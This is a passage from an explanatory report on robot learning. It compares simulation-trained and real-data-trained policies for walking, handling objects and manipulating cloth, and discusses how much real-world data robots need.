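A year later, the same hand could manipulate a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated the randomization by widening the range of each setting whenever the policy did well within the current range, so the simulated worlds became more varied. They also improved the simulated hand by matching its joint movements to recordings from the real one. In ten trials, the hand solved cubes that needed 15 face rotations six times and the hardest cubes, which needed 26, twice.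 Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, sensors in the cube reported its state, and training took months.

Simulation training then came to need much less hardware. Earlier projects had spread their simulations over thousands of ordinary processor cores. By 2021, NVIDIA had a simulator that ran entirely on a graphics processor, and Rudin and colleagues used it to train ANYmal on a single workstation. Training took less than four minutes for flat ground and less than 20 for rough ground. They list earlier policies for four-legged robots that took between 12 and 120 hours. *DeXtreme* (2022) describes a follow-up to OpenAI's work on robot hands that used far less computing and a hand that cost about a tenth as much.

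In the training run reported by Rudin and colleagues, each update used 24 movements from each of 4,096 simulated robots, or 98,304 movements. Over 1,500 updates, that comes to about 147 million movements, which would take one robot 34 days at 50 movements a second. The run took less than 20 minutes, so an hour of computing yields at least 100 days of simulated walking. Matching that would take about 2,500 real robots practising without a break. This simulator would take about 16 minutes to produce the 660 robot-hours behind the phone-packing result, if it could simulate phone packing as quickly as walking.

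But an hour of simulated practice isn't necessarily worth an hour of real practice. PPO uses a lot of experience because simulated experience is easy to generate. STRIDE needed 13 minutes of experience, while Rudin and colleagues used 34 days. However, STRIDE only taught robots to walk straight ahead, while Rudin and colleagues taught ANYmal to follow changing commands over stairs and obstacles.

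### Two humanoids in 15 minutes

Humanoids took longer to reach these training speeds. They have more joints to coordinate and fall more easily, and the randomization they need for reliable transfer had pushed training back up to several hours. In December 2025, Seo and colleagues at Amazon cut this to 15 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a consumer gaming graphics card. They trained walking policies that controlled all the joints of two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, whereas their earlier work had controlled only some of a humanoid's joints.

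The policies learned on a mix of flat and rough ground. The simulator randomized the robots' weight, the friction of the ground, the delay before an action took effect and how stiffly the joints followed commands. For the G1, it also varied the centre of mass. The simulator pushed each robot every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version. The target speed and direction changed every 10 seconds. A fifth of the time the target was zero, so that the robots also learned to stand still.

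Much of the improvement came from replacing PPO, an algorithm that learns from each batch of experience and then discards it. Seo and colleagues used two algorithms, FastSAC and FastTD3, that store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. Reusing experience helps most when the simulator is slow, as it is when simulating rough ground. Both trained robots to walk in much less time than PPO, which performed poorly under the frequent pushes.

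The researchers also simplified the reward. Humanoid projects often use more than 20 terms, each with a weight to tune, but Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten. The robots earned points for matching the target speed, lifting their feet and not falling, and lost points for leaning, crossing their feet, adopting extreme postures or moving jerkily. The penalties started small and grew as the robots learned to stay up longer, which made it easier to experiment early on.

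They then ran the policies on real G1 and T1 robots. They also trained the G1 to copy recorded human movements, using four larger graphics processors. The real G1 danced for more than two minutes, lifted a box and made a pushing motion. These demonstrations show that a policy trained this quickly can work on hardware, but the paper gives no success rates or counts of falls for the real robots.

Other researchers have since confirmed the training speed. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, ran Amazon's published code on an H100, a data-centre processor. FastSAC reached the target after about nine and a half minutes, while PPO did not reach it within an hour. The target came from Amazon's test for FastSAC, and Amazon's test for PPO is less demanding, so the comparison somewhat favours FastSAC. The ground is also fairly gentle, with bumps and pits of only a few centimetres.

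Their own method, XSoma, is faster still. It trains a network to predict how the robot's body will respond to each action, and trains the policy on these predictions, which take much less computation than the full simulation. XSoma reached the same target in two and a half minutes on one H100 and in 46 seconds on four. These times leave out starting and compiling the program, which takes between 20 seconds and about three minutes. Bohlinger and Peters have not yet tried these policies on a real robot.

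### Why walking suits simulation

OpenAI's robot hand came before the walking policies trained in minutes, but walking was the first skill to transfer routinely from simulation to real robots. Xue, He and colleagues (2025) observe in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* that humanoids could do backflips before they could open doors using only a camera.

Walking was learned first partly because a walking robot touches very little. Contact is difficult to simulate accurately and takes up much of the computing time. Rudin and colleagues could ignore contact everywhere except at the feet, shanks, knees and main body, and once the robots had learned not to crash, the simulation ran about twice as fast. The ground can be simulated as a simple surface with a height and a friction value. A hand turning a block touches it in many changing places, with fingertips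 that deform, though OpenAI's simulator treated them as rigid. On the real hand, the block sometimes caught on a screw hole missing from the simulation, and when the hand was given a ball, it failed after a few turns.

The physics of the body is also well known, because a leg is a chain of rigid parts and engineers have long had equations for how such chains move. The main unknown is how the motors behave, which developers can measure once and reuse for every walking task. When a robot handles objects, the physics changes with each one, because a sock, a key and an orange respond differently to the same grip.

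Walking also needs little information about the surroundings. Robots have crossed very uneven ground without seeing it, using only sensors in their own bodies, so the simulator doesn't have to produce realistic images. When ANYmal used a map of the ground, the map was the weak point.

Success is also easy to measure, because a robot that moves at the requested speed and stays upright is walking. The simulator has the exact speed at every moment, whereas a real robot has to estimate it. The score improves gradually as the robot gets better, which gives the training algorithm useful feedback from the start. When a robot is learning to open a door, the score can fall even as it makes progress. Xue and colleagues found that a robot that grasped the handle before it had learned to turn it could lose points for straining its motors, so it learned to leave the handle alone.

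Finally, walking tolerates small errors better than a task like putting a key in a lock, which fails if the key is a centimetre off. If a foot lands a centimetre off target, the next step can correct for it, and the random pushes used in training teach the policy to recover.

### The trials that remain

Faster training helps most with work done entirely on the computer. Rudin and colleagues found that their early policies sometimes made the robot drag a leg or carry its body too high or too low, and they had to adjust the reward until the policy suited the real robot. With 20-minute runs, they could try many versions in a day.

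But each round also includes a trial on hardware, which a faster simulator does not shorten. If training takes 12 hours, as it did for one earlier four-legged robot, and trying the policy on the robot and working out what went wrong takes another four (an invented figure), a round takes 16 hours. Cutting training to 15 minutes shortens the round to four and a quarter hours, almost four times faster. Cutting training again, to under a minute, shortens the round by only about another 6%. A better simulator could reduce the number of rounds, but developers only find out whether it is better by running the robot.

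Hardware trials also damage robots. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe breakages as one of the main problems they had to overcome with OpenAI's hand, and the wrist joint that carried the most load broke most often. Repairs took time and often changed how the hand behaved, so results from before and after a repair were not strictly comparable. For the Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues worked with the hand's maker to strengthen the parts that kept failing. A larger pulley in the wrist made one tendon last more than three times as long, and better tensioners made the finger tendons last five to ten times longer.

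## Whether simulation can teach robots to handle objects

Most jobs that people want robots to do involve handling objects. If simulation can't teach this as well as it teaches walking, people will have to gather much of the experience on real robots. According to *MolmoB0T* (2026), the prevailing view is that a policy trained in simulation also needs at least some real-world data before it can work outside the simulator. Several teams tested that view in 2026.

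### Why contact is hard to simulate

A simulator must calculate how hard two touching surfaces push on each other and whether they stick or slip. With hard objects, a tiny error in position causes a large error in force. If a peg presses on the rim of a hole, it jams, and pushing harder makes the jam worse.

*TDC* (2026), which presents a training method for tasks like this, calls the mismatch between simulated and real contact physics the central challenge. System identification helps, but the simulator's contact model is too simple to reproduce real contact fully. Developers can also let the policy choose only positions and leave a springy controller to absorb the errors. Such a controller usually has the same fixed stiffness in every direction, but inserting a peg may require pushing firmly along the hole and only gently sideways.

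Small errors in shape matter too. *Function-Preserving Data Generation for Zero-Shot Real-to-Sim-to-Real Manipulation* (Xiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on simulated tools and gears of many shapes. Stretching an object also changed its holes and the surfaces where parts meet, so parts no longer fitted together. In simulated tests, policies trained on the stretched objects could still pick things up almost every time, but they succeeded at most 65% of the time at fastening screws, assembling parts and removing a gear. Policies trained on objects whose working surfaces stayed intact succeeded at those three tasks more than 80% of the time.

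Soft objects are even harder to simulate, because six numbers describe a rigid object's position and orientation, while a shirt can fold in endless ways. *SimWeaver* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several simulators on the same movements. In NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, the cloth became unstable and the robot failed to grasp the garment. In another simulator, the robot passed partly through the cloth. Grippers make the problem worse because most lack touch sensing and close with nearly full force, so the simulator has to model several layers of fabric squeezed into almost no space.

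Each material also has to be modeled in its own way. *RoboSimStudio* (2026) describes 18 simulated tasks that people built by adjusting the physics until the simulated object moved like the real one. Simulating plugging in a connector required very precise shapes, and simulating a leaf required a model of how thin things bend and spring back.

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) argues that limited touch sensors and poor models of hand motors have kept simulation training from spreading from robot legs to hands. Cameras also cause problems. Hu and colleagues found that their three cameras, all the same model, showed colours differently, and that the colours from a single camera drifted. They reproduced both effects in training. When they left them out, the real robot failed every attempt at all five tasks.

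### Picking and placing without real-robot data

Walking policies learn by trial and error, while policies for handling objects more often learn by copying demonstrations. In a simulator, a program can provide these demonstrations instead of a person. The simulator has the exact position of every object, so ordinary planning software can compute where to grasp, how to move and when to let go. The policy then learns to make the same movements from camera images and joint readings, the only inputs it will have on the real robot.

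Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI used this method to train MolmoBot, a vision-language-action model, without any data from real robots. Their software drew on more than 200,000 virtual indoor scenes and produced 1.7 million demonstrations. It varied the lighting, textures, friction, camera positions and starting positions. It also disturbed the robot's movements and retried failed grasps, so the model could learn to recover from mistakes.

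The researchers then tested MolmoBot on a real arm at tables in four settings, with 120 trials per policy. MolmoBot picked and placed objects successfully in 79.2% of its trials. π0.5, a policy from Physical Intelligence trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded in 39.2%.

The two policies differ in design as well as training data. To isolate the effect of the data, the researchers trained a model with the design of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, only on their simulated data. It scored 46.5%, well above the original π0, which has the same design but learned from real data.

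But 46.5% is only seven points above π0.5's score, and with 120 trials each, that gap could be chance. It is also 33 points below the score of MolmoBot, which learned from the same simulated data, so much of MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 probably comes from its design. Nobody has trained MolmoBot's design on 10,000 hours of real data for comparison.

Smaller experiments that tested only picking up objects gave some idea of what made the data useful. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 demonstrations improved real-world success. Adding more virtual houses made little difference, and adding more kinds of objects helped in the simulator but not on the real robot. Each of these real-world results comes from only 30 trials.

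The researchers also tried a harder task: having a two-armed wheeled robot pull open three real doors. In nine attempts, the robot grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice. The same kind of policy opened 77.7% of doors in simulation. Hardware faults disrupted the real trials, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop came from the simulator, but two successes in nine are not much evidence that the skill transfers.

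MolmoBot's training covered only rigid and hinged objects, because the researchers needed objects they could simulate accurately. They expect reliable use may still require data from the place where the robot will work, including the robot's failures and people's corrections.

### Turning 45 demonstrations into 4,800

Writing a planning program is harder for a humanoid, which has to keep its balance while it reaches. In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from human demonstrations instead. They photographed a room with a smartphone, and an AI agent used the pictures to build a simulated copy with working hinges and realistic weights. People then steered a virtual Unitree G1 through three tasks, 15 times each. In the first, the robot walks to a table and puts a banana in a basket. In the second, it squats to pick up a hat and places it on a cabinet. In the third, it carries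 a basket of fruit in both hands, closes a cabinet door with its foot and sets the basket on a stool.

Software adapted these 45 recordings to new positions of the robot and the objects, and ran each new version in the simulator. If the robot stopped a little off target, the software could move the object to suit the robot and try again, which is much easier in a simulator than in a real room. It kept only the 4,800 successful runs.

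The researchers trained a policy on 800 simulated demonstrations per task and tested it on a real G1, with 20 trials per task. It completed 66.7% of the trials. The same model completed 46.7% when trained on 100 real demonstrations per task and 43.3% when trained on 100 simulated ones. Simulated demonstrations were therefore about as useful as the same number of real ones, and the first policy did better because it was trained on eight times as many.

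Simulation saved a modest amount of time. It produced successful demonstrations 1.8 times as fast, on average, as people steering the real robot, and it used eight graphics cards. Reconstructing the room and seven objects took just over seven hours and cost about $23. At the reported rates, 100 real demonstrations of each task would take about eight hours to record, and 800 of each about 65 hours. Yang and colleagues did not test a policy trained on 800 real demonstrations per task, so their result shows only that training in simulation can beat training on about one working day of real data. The advantage could grow, because it's easier to add graphics cards than robots and operators.

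Simulation also makes it easier to train robots on varied arrangements. When the researchers moved the robot's starting point or the objects, or swapped in a different object and destination, the policy trained on real data succeeded in 23 of 100 trials. A policy whose simulated training covered these changes succeeded in 69. Recording real demonstrations of these changes would have required people to set up each arrangement by hand.

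Realistic images helped the robot far more with picking up the banana than with walking to the table. Trained on 100 simulated demonstrations drawn in ordinary computer graphics, it reached the table in 18 of 20 trials but picked up the banana in only three. With images built from the photographs, it reached the table every time and picked up the banana in ten.

The remaining difference between simulated and real images may also explain why adding 100 real demonstrations per task to the 800 simulated ones lowered the success rate from 66.7% to 53.3%. In a small follow-up test, the researchers kept the simulated movements but replaced their images with real ones, and the robot succeeded in all ten trials. The movements had transferred well, but the simulated images had limited the policy's performance.

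Mixing simulated data with human demonstrations doesn't always hurt. In *HyperSim*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026) taught a humanoid to move an object from a deep bin into one of two others. Training on simulated data alone gave 75% success, and adding a few dozen human demonstrations raised it to 95%. With 20 trials per policy, that is a difference of four successes.

Yang and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest general AI models of 2026, to generate demonstrations for the same tasks. It took five to six hours to produce 50 successful demonstrations of each of the first two tasks, while their own software took about half an hour. It produced none for the basket task. Policies trained on its demonstrations succeeded in 4 of 40 real trials. A general AI model can't yet replace the specialised software for this work, at least when used this way.

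### Rooms the robot hasn't seen

In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) tested how well simulated and real demonstrations prepare a robot for unfamiliar rooms. They generated about 200,000 simulated demonstrations of 35 kitchen tasks in 100 virtual houses. They trained a policy on these demonstrations, ran it in other simulated homes, and trained it further on recordings of those attempts. The recordings included awkward positions that the policy's own small errors lead to and that a perfect planner never gets into.

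For comparison, the researchers further trained π0.5 on either 50 or 200 real demonstrations per task, all from one mock kitchen. They scored each policy by task progress, the share of a task's steps it completed. In that kitchen, SimVLA averaged 54.4%, compared with about 45% for the policy trained on 50 real demonstrations per task and 67.8% for the one trained on 200.

Task progress gives credit for a robot that picks up a bowl and then fails to open the drawer. Complete successes are less flattering, and they also show how badly the real-data policy did elsewhere:

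| Policy | Mock kitchen | Pantry | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimVLA, with no real demonstrations | 38 of 100 | 26 of 60 | 9 of 20 |
| π0.5 with 200 real demonstrations per task | 58 of 100 | 3 of 60 | 0 of 20 |

The tasks differed across the three places, so the fair comparison is between the two policies within each place. The robot learned to work in one kitchen from the real demonstrations and learned more general skills from the simulated ones. But part of that difference comes from the simulated demonstrations covering 100 houses, while the real ones covered a single kitchen. Demonstrations from 20 real kitchens might have transferred much better, though they would have cost much more to collect.

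Training without real demonstrations still required measurements from the real robot. Baik and Lee used these measurements to adjust their simulation, a process called system identification, which reduced the average error in the simulated hand's position from 83 millimetres to 13.

A policy trained in simulation is limited by what its developers thought to include in the training. Baik and Lee also compared SimVLA with MolmoBot in simulation, using the same wheeled robot. When the robot couldn't see the object from where it started, MolmoBot never succeeded, but SimVLA often did because its demonstrations included turning and moving around to look for things.

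### What to vary, and how much realism to add

Developers who use domain randomization have to decide what to randomize. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, ran more than 10,000 real trials to find out what helps. They trained a vision-language-action model on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five two-armed tasks, including pressing a bell, stacking bowls and hitting a block with a hammer. Then they varied one thing at a time in the simulator and tested each resulting policy on the real robot. Averaged over the five tasks, the results were:

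| What varied during training | Real-world success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

Varying the table height and camera position helped most. If the table is always at the same height and the camera never moves, an object at a given point in the image is always at the same point in space, so the policy can memorise how far to reach. When the height and viewpoint vary, it has to infer the object's position. Changing the background or camera position at every time step, instead of once per attempt, helped further, by up to 13 percentage points on one task.

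Jin and colleagues compared simulations with three levels of image quality. Real-world success improved from the low to the medium level, which added realistic simulation of light, but barely improved beyond that. More realistic physics also helped, though less than more realistic images.

In OpenAI's work on a robot hand, by contrast, varying the simulated physics was essential, probably because the task was different. A hand that turns a block with its fingertips depends on friction at every moment, while a gripper that puts down a cup only needs to be in the right place. Results with cups and bowls therefore don't show that physics hardly matters for screws or cloth.

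Trial and error also helped a lot. In a separate experiment, a policy that had only copied demonstrations succeeded 5.6% of the time on the real robot. Further practice in an unvaried simulator raised this to 33.4%, and practice in a varied one raised it to 42.8%, the best average in the study. Even that policy hit the block with the hammer in only 16.2% of attempts. The study used 100 demonstrations per task, far fewer than MolmoBot's 1.7 million, so its results are better evidence of which techniques help than of how far simulation can go.

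### Soft objects and tight fits

Some of the highest success rates now come from tasks that simulators used to handle badly. Hu and colleagues found that common simulators failed with cloth, so they improved one of their own. They gave the simulated fabrics the weight, stiffness, stretch and friction that standard textile tests had measured in real ones. Policies trained on 200 simulated demonstrations per task averaged 91% success on five real tasks with cloth and plastic bags, and stayed above 80% on each. When the policies had to grasp silk in surroundings that looked different from those in training, the simulation-trained policy succeeded every time, while policies trained on real data succeeded 9% to 70% of the time.

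Other work on cloth supports this, with lower success rates. *RotateIt! Fast and Reliable Single-Arm Garment Unfolding via Online-Adaptive Dynamic Rotation* (2026) reports a 75.6% success rate at unfolding eight real garments that were not in the training data, only 3.4 points lower than in simulation. In *FabricBench* (2026), the tasks that were hardest in the simulator were also hardest on the real robot, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across six tasks. A developer could use such a simulator to identify difficult tasks early. *Instant-Fold* (2026), which covers folding, lists remaining failures, including arms that block the overhead camera's view, movements the robot can't carry out, and fabric that behaves differently from its simulated version.

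Robots have also improved at tasks that depend on force. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained robots entirely in simulation, by trial and error, to push pegs into holes with as little as 0.02 millimetres to spare, less than the width of a human hair. Cameras are of little use at that scale, so the policy guided the peg using fingertip sensors that measured force in three directions. The reward for pushing down stayed small until the peg was lined up, which discouraged the robot from forcing it. A policy trained only with a hexagonal peg succeeded in 95% of attempts at eight real insertion tasks it had not practised.

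Ma and colleagues' work bears on Brooks's argument about touch. OpenAI had left touch out of its policy, but this team got simulated force readings to transfer to a real robot by smoothing them and reducing them to three numbers. However, people had made the task much easier by guiding the robot to the hole beforehand to record the position and by starting it with the part already in its gripper.

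Xiang and colleagues covered longer tasks, with wrenches, screws and gears. Their policies learned from 3,000 simulated demonstrations per task and averaged 82% success on the real robot, or 68% when the lighting changed during the attempt. One workstation could generate the demonstrations for a task in about two hours at most. In *ConCent* (2026), a policy trained in simulation from a single demonstration put blocks into a shape-sorting box in 16 of 20 attempts. The policy transferred to the real robot because the simulator reproduced the contact that mattered, between the block and the edges of the hole.

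### Learned simulators

For materials that are hard to describe with equations, developers can train a policy on the predictions of a network, often called a world model, as XSoma does for walking. In principle, a world model could learn how cloth behaves from video of cloth. But Brooks's objection to video applies here too, because a model trained on ordinary video may show a grasp that looks convincing without getting the grip right.

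Results from world models so far are weaker than those from the best conventional simulators. *Learning to unfold cloth* (2026) describes a robot that used a world model to unfold towels and succeeded in 72% of real-world attempts. The developers trained the model in a conventional simulator, so it inherited that simulator's physics. The real robot also had trouble because its depth camera became unreliable close to the cloth.

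In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) started with a model that generates video and trained it as a robot policy that predicts both the next camera images and the robot's next movements. They used about 800 simulated demonstrations for each of four tasks, and training took about three days on 40 data-centre processors.

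On a real arm, the policy succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts (35%) across four tasks: lifting a banana, lifting a brick, opening a drawer and putting a strawberry in a bowl. A policy of a different design, trained on 50 real demonstrations per task, succeeded in 10 of 40. The difference is too small to show that either approach is better, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that it does. They were testing whether a model of this kind could transfer at all.

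### What would settle the dispute

Robots no longer always need real demonstrations to learn to handle objects. For picking, placing and carrying ordinary household objects, training in simulation can match or beat training on the 50 to 100 real demonstrations per task that a research team might record. It is less clear whether simulation can beat a large and varied set of real data, because only MolmoBot was compared with a model trained on such a set, and the two models also differed in design.

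None of these robots could do such work unattended. At MolmoBot's success rate of 79.2%, a robot attempting 500 picks a day (an invented figure) would fail about 100 times, and somebody would have to deal with many of those failures. Even a 95% success rate per step is low for longer jobs, because a robot that has to get ten steps right in a row would finish only about 60% of the time.

People who doubt simulation can also point out that the best results on difficult contact came from simplified tasks. The pegs were rigid, and the robot knew where the holes were. The cloth was soft, but folding it takes little precise force. A good test would combine the difficulties. For example, a robot could find a cable on a cluttered bench, pick it up and plug it in, or, as Brooks suggests, reach into the inner pocket of a bag and take out the right object. It would have to do this with no real-world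 demonstrations, in several places its developers had not scanned or measured, and succeed at least 99% of the time. The test would need thousands of attempts, because a few dozen are barely enough to distinguish 99% from 95%.

The test should compare a robot trained in simulation with one that has the same hardware and policy design but was trained on thousands of hours of real practice at many sites. If the simulation-trained robot did as well, developers wouldn't need real demonstrations and could teach new skills about as fast as they could add computers. If its success rate stalled at 80% even with more simulated practice, while the other robot kept improving, the simulator's physics would be the limit. Robots would then learn this kind of work only as fast as people could deploy them and collect data from their work.

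## How much real-world practice robots still need

Where simulators fall short, robots have to learn from the real world, but there are very few recordings of robots doing things. In a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) put the shortage at about 100,000 years of data.

### What the 100,000 years measures

Goldberg estimated how long a person would need to read or view all the text and images used to train large AI models. In a 2025 interview with The Robot Report, *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, Goldberg gave the same figure for text alone, and text alone is roughly enough to reach it. Suppose a language model learns from 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words. A person reading 240 words a minute, day and night,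 would need nearly 90,000 years to read them.

Training a robot requires video paired with the commands that moved the robot. The largest such dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, it would take 100,000 years to produce a robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT.

This works as an illustration but not as a forecast, because it assumes that data collection never speeds up. If people recorded one year of data in the first year and doubled the pace annually, the total would pass 100,000 years after about 17 years. Some companies have already sped up far more than that. When the robotics company Generalist announced a model in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* in November 2025, it was adding more than 10,000 hours of recordings a week, or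 about 59 years of data a year. Goldberg himself forecasts only that there will be no humanoid surgeons or butlers within ten years.

### Why robots may need less

A year of reading and a year of movement are hard to compare, and nobody has worked out how to convert one into the other. The reader in the example takes in four words a second, while the phone-packing policy produced about 480 numbers a second as three cameras filmed. An hour of robot data therefore contains much more than an hour of reading, although a lot of it is repetitive, since successive images of a hand approaching a cup look much alike. Goldberg expects robots to need more data than language models because moving is more complex than writing.

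People need far less practice. An 18-year-old has been awake for about 105,000 hours, or 12 years in total, and can learn most manual jobs. But people also learn to write from far less text than language models, which train on more than a person could read in 100,000 years. The figure for robots reflects how much data current training methods use, so better methods could reduce it.

Robots also benefit from what their models learn before getting any robot data. A vision-language-action model starts out knowing what a cup looks like and what "put it on the shelf" means. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets other companies adapt its models, and said pretraining substantially reduces the data needed for a new task, place or robot. The company is promoting its own product, but its results on Holson's household tasks support the claim,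 since most of the tasks needed less than nine hours of data.

Some skills even carry over to a different robot. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), π0.7, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, folded clothes with two industrial arms that it had used only for other tasks. It had learned to fold on much smaller, hobby-grade arms. If this works widely, companies can pool recordings from many kinds of robots.

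Artificial data could fill another part of the gap. MolmoBot, which was trained in simulation, beat a model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data at picking and placing, although Goldberg had earlier called simulation "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. Developers can also use AI to generate recordings. In NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5*, a humanoid model trained partly on generated data succeeded only 38.3% of the time at 12 tasks involving new kinds of action, up from 13.1% for the previous model.

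### Where real data comes from

The sources of real-world data differ in what they cost and what they leave out:

| Source | What it costs | How fast it grows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and a skilled operator | One hour of data per hour of work | Natural speed and, usually, a sense of force |
| Hand-held or wearable recorders | A cheap device and a person | As fast as people can be hired | The robot's own body and motor commands |
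| Existing video of people | Almost nothing | YouTube already has about 35,000 years of video | Forces, exact movements and motor commands |
| Robots practising | Robots, repairs and people to reset the scene | With the number of robots | Variety, unless they practise in many places |
| Robots at work | Customers cover much of the cost | With sales | Tasks that robots can't do yet |

Teleoperation gives the most directly useful data, but eight hours of tedious work yields only eight hours of recordings, as Goldberg told UC Berkeley News in an interview published by The Robot Report. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, recording 100,000 years of data, or 876 million hours, would cost about $17.5 billion. Tesla's planned capital spending for 2026 was about $20 billion, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), so a large technology company could afford the wages. It would have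 more trouble finding the equivalent of 438,000 people to work full-time for a year, and enough robots for them to operate.

Recording devices let people collect training data without a robot. A person wears or holds the device while doing an ordinary job, and it records how their hands move. People work faster this way than when they steer a robot, because they can feel what they are touching and see it without a delay. But a model trained on these recordings has never controlled a robot, so it still has to learn how the robot's arms and grippers respond.

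Ordinary video is cheaper still, but Goldberg points out that software can't reliably recover exact finger movements from a flat image. Companies now record new video from the worker's point of view, which at least keeps the hands in view. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on more than a million hours of this video, which it described as about 170 years of waking experience. That figure assumes 16-hour days. At 24 hours a day, the total is about 114 years, or roughly a thousandth of Goldberg's gap. Brooks's objection still applies, because a camera on someone's head doesn't record what their fingertips feel.

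### How performance grows with data

The most detailed public results come from Generalist, which has an obvious interest in showing that its data pays off. Its first large model, GEN-0, learned from 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. To measure the value of this data, the company pretrained copies of the model on different amounts of it and then trained each copy further on the same 16 sets of tasks. It checked how closely each copy could predict the next movement in recordings it had not seen. The error followed a power law:

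L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the prediction error, D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants that the company fitted to the results for each set of tasks. If α were 0.1 (an invented value), ten times as much data would cut the error by about a fifth, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. Under a power law, each further improvement takes more data than the last, but a company can estimate how much it will need before it starts collecting. The model also has to be large enough to benefit. Versions with 1 billion adjustable numbers stopped improving early, while versions with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

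Better predictions also led to better performance on real robots. More pretraining raised the success rate even when the model had only 5.6 hours of data from the tasks. But the highest success rates, up to 99% on some tasks, came from using all the pretraining data plus more than 550 hours of task data. If success keeps rising with more data, data is still a limit, so these results weaken Generalist's claim that robotics was "no longer limited by data".

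Five months later, the company needed much less data for each task. Generalist's *GEN-1* describes a model pretrained on more than 500,000 hours of recordings from wearable devices, with no robot data at all. It then learned each task from about one hour of data from a real robot:

| Task | GEN-0's design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
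| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns are the clearest evidence that pretraining helps, because only the pretraining differs between them. On average, it raised success from 19% to 64%. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret because GEN-1 had not only nearly twice as much data, but also more computing power, better algorithms and practice by trial and error. Generalist says that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that some jobs need a higher success rate than that.

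The phone-packing robots described earlier needed about 660 robot-hours of practice to reach a similar success rate. The two results aren't directly comparable because the phones, robots and steps differed, but they suggest cheap recordings of people can replace a lot of expensive robot time.

The company's next model could learn simple tasks from even less data. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, such as twisting the lid off a jar, after a single demonstration. Five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%. A customer could show a robot a new task in a few minutes, but would still have to raise the success rate from 83% to a useful level.

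Robots need varied practice as well as more hours of it. Generalist found that the quality and variety of its data mattered more than the amount. Similarly, in SimVLA's tests, real demonstrations from a single kitchen were of little use elsewhere, so an hour in a new building may teach a robot more than a hundred hours in a familiar one.

### Continuing on the real robot after simulation

A company can save robot time by training a policy in a simulator first and then continuing on the real robot, but the policy can get worse when it starts learning from real experience. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind carried out more than 100 training runs on real robots to find out how to prevent this (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026, *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*). An arm had to find a cube using a camera and lift it, a four-legged robot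 had to follow joystick commands, and a remote-controlled race car had to park as quickly as possible. The car was especially hard to simulate because its tyres skid.

They used an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will lead to. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions with high predicted reward. Like FastSAC, the algorithm reuses stored experience, so it needs less time on the robot.

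The critic learned its ratings in the simulator, and some of them are wrong on the real robot. If it overrates an action, the actor chooses that action more often. This puts the robot in situations that were rare in the simulator, where the critic's ratings are even less accurate. As these errors grow, the policy can lose the skill it learned in the simulator.

The solution is to let the critic catch up before changing the policy much. As and colleagues show why with an approximate bound on how far a bad critic can push the policy off course:

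‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ β · ‖C‖ · q^M · ‖e‖

θ is the set of numbers in the policy's network after an update, and θ* is what they would be if the critic had fully caught up. The critic's error before the update is e, C measures how strongly that error affects the policy, and β is the size of each policy step. The critic gets M updates for every policy update, and each one leaves at most a fraction q of the error. If q is 0.9, 20 critic updates leave at most about 12% of the error. A larger M or a smaller β therefore reduces the effect of the critic's error on the policy.

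The researchers combined these two changes with a third, keeping older experience in the training mix instead of learning only from new attempts. With all three changes, As and colleagues got steady improvement on all three robots. Learning only from new data, or updating both networks equally often, could make training unstable.

The tasks were simple, and a person still had to put the robot back after each attempt. Each race car attempt lasted 250 steps at 60 steps a second, so somebody had to reset the car after about four seconds of driving. A company that wants thousands of robots to practise will need them to learn without manual resets, which the researchers left to future work.

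### Building a fleet to collect the data

Tesla could collect driving data cheaply because people bought its cars to drive them. Makers of humanoid robots can't yet do the same, because few customers will buy a robot until it can do useful work, and robots may not learn to do useful work until thousands of them have practised.

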